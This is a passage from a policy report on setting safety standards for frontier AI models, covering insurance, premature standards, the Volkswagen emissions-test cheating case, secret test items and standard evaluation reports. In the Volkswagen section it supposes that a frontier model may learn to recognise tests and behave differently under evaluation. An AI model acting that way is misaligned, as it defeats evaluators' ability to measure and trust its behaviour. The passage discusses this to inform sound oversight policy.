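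Insurance also works best for ordinary losses. More than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues think covering the worst cases, such as biological weapons or loss of control, would need special arrangements, possibly including government guarantees. Insurers would therefore push hardest for standards on failures that businesses already worry about, and less for standards on catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover. Insurers and a company that sells AI insurance contributed to the paper, so its estimate that cover worth billions is achievable by 2030 deserves some caution.

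Insurers also care only about losses they have to pay for. Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, never limited cuts to users in its table saw standard. Health insurers and employers often paid for the injuries, but they could not set the manufacturers' premiums.

### Standards that come too early

These remedies all aim to produce a standard sooner, which some researchers think could do harm. If a standard adopts a weak method, companies will build their testing around it and resist changing it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a paper by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, gives an example from research on the internal workings of AI models. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. A standard based on either of the first two studies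 would have made an incomplete explanation compulsory.

Early standards may also favour the companies that helped to write them. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) warns that large firms can tie a standard to their own tools or make compliance too expensive for smaller ones. This matters less for frontier models than for most products, since training one already costs so much. A law can also exempt small developers, as California's strictest requirements do. But the independent evaluators who need to use the standard are often small, and one that required a particular company's software could shut them out.

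Passing the test can also become the goal, and Volkswagen is the clearest case. In September 2015 the EPA accused it of selling about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

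The emissions standard had a measurable quantity, a numerical limit and a test that any laboratory could repeat, all of which standards for frontier models lack. That repeatability made cheating possible, because every car followed the same published driving pattern. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

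Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests. A frontier model may learn to recognise tests even if its developer never intended it to, and the developer may be unable to find out. This kind of cheating could therefore be harder to prevent and prove in AI than in cars.

But the Volkswagen case is weak evidence against setting a standard early, because the American laboratory test was predictable and dated from the 1970s. The emissions limit was also essential to enforcement. Without it, the West Virginia researchers would have found some dirty cars, but the EPA would have had no violation to pursue.

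### Revision dates, secret tasks and standard reports

Each of these dangers can be at least partly addressed. Revision dates limit how long a weak method can last. With a fixed date, those who want to keep the method have to justify it, whereas critics would otherwise have to persuade a busy committee to reopen it. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to stay open to change so that a young field does not lock in its assumptions, and they want guidelines tested in practice before anyone relies on them.

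Secret and varied test items make it harder to prepare for a particular test. The EU took a similar approach to diesel cheating. From September 2017, it required new types of car to pass a test it had already been developing on real roads, where traffic and weather differ every time. Secrecy is harder to maintain with AI models, because when evaluators send questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. A secret question may therefore be safe to use only once, unless the evaluators control the computers or can trust the developer not to look. Replacing the questions every time is expensive, and a model may still recognise that a new question is a test.

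Standards bodies could also standardise the reports before setting limits. Biologists did this in 2001 for microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Their rules, cited by Lan and colleagues, list the minimum information that others need to interpret and repeat an experiment. Wasi and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI systems, using a computer-readable label with a version number. Every country would receive the same measurements and could apply its own limits to them. The proposed label covers bias, energy use and the origin of training data, so a label for frontier models would need very different contents.

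A useful evaluation report would also show the result under each reasonable scoring rule, so that a developer could not publish only the result it preferred. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) conclude from other technologies, including nanotechnology and the internet, that shared definitions and measurements should come early.

Reporting rules are probably the safest part of a standard to settle now, because a poor one wastes some effort but does not approve a dangerous model. But reporting alone does not require anyone to act on a result, so the standard should also set a date for considering the first limits.

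The table matches the four causes of delay to the remedies that address them.

| Cause of delay | Remedies | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| No performance criterion | Provisional criteria; standard reports before limits; a code of practice | The FAA required ground proximity warnings over four months before it had a detailed standard, but early systems gave many false warnings. The EU code took nine months and leaves the limits to developers. |
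| Slow research and outdated tests | Revision dates; secret and replaceable tasks; a permanent investigator | Vascik and colleagues find examples of rules that improved this way in aviation, but accident rates were already falling. Secret tasks are hard to reuse when developers run the servers. |
| Companies' incentives | Default rules; independent auditors; insurers | Treatment standards for hazardous waste arrived by the final date. Insurers founded a testing laboratory for electrical hazards. For frontier models, the two highest levels of audit are not yet feasible. |
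| Approval procedures | Statutory deadlines; zero drafts; common specifications | OSHA standards with deadlines took 55 months on average, against 93 for all. NHTSA and PHMSA missed theirs. Zero drafts and common specifications have no record yet for frontier models. |
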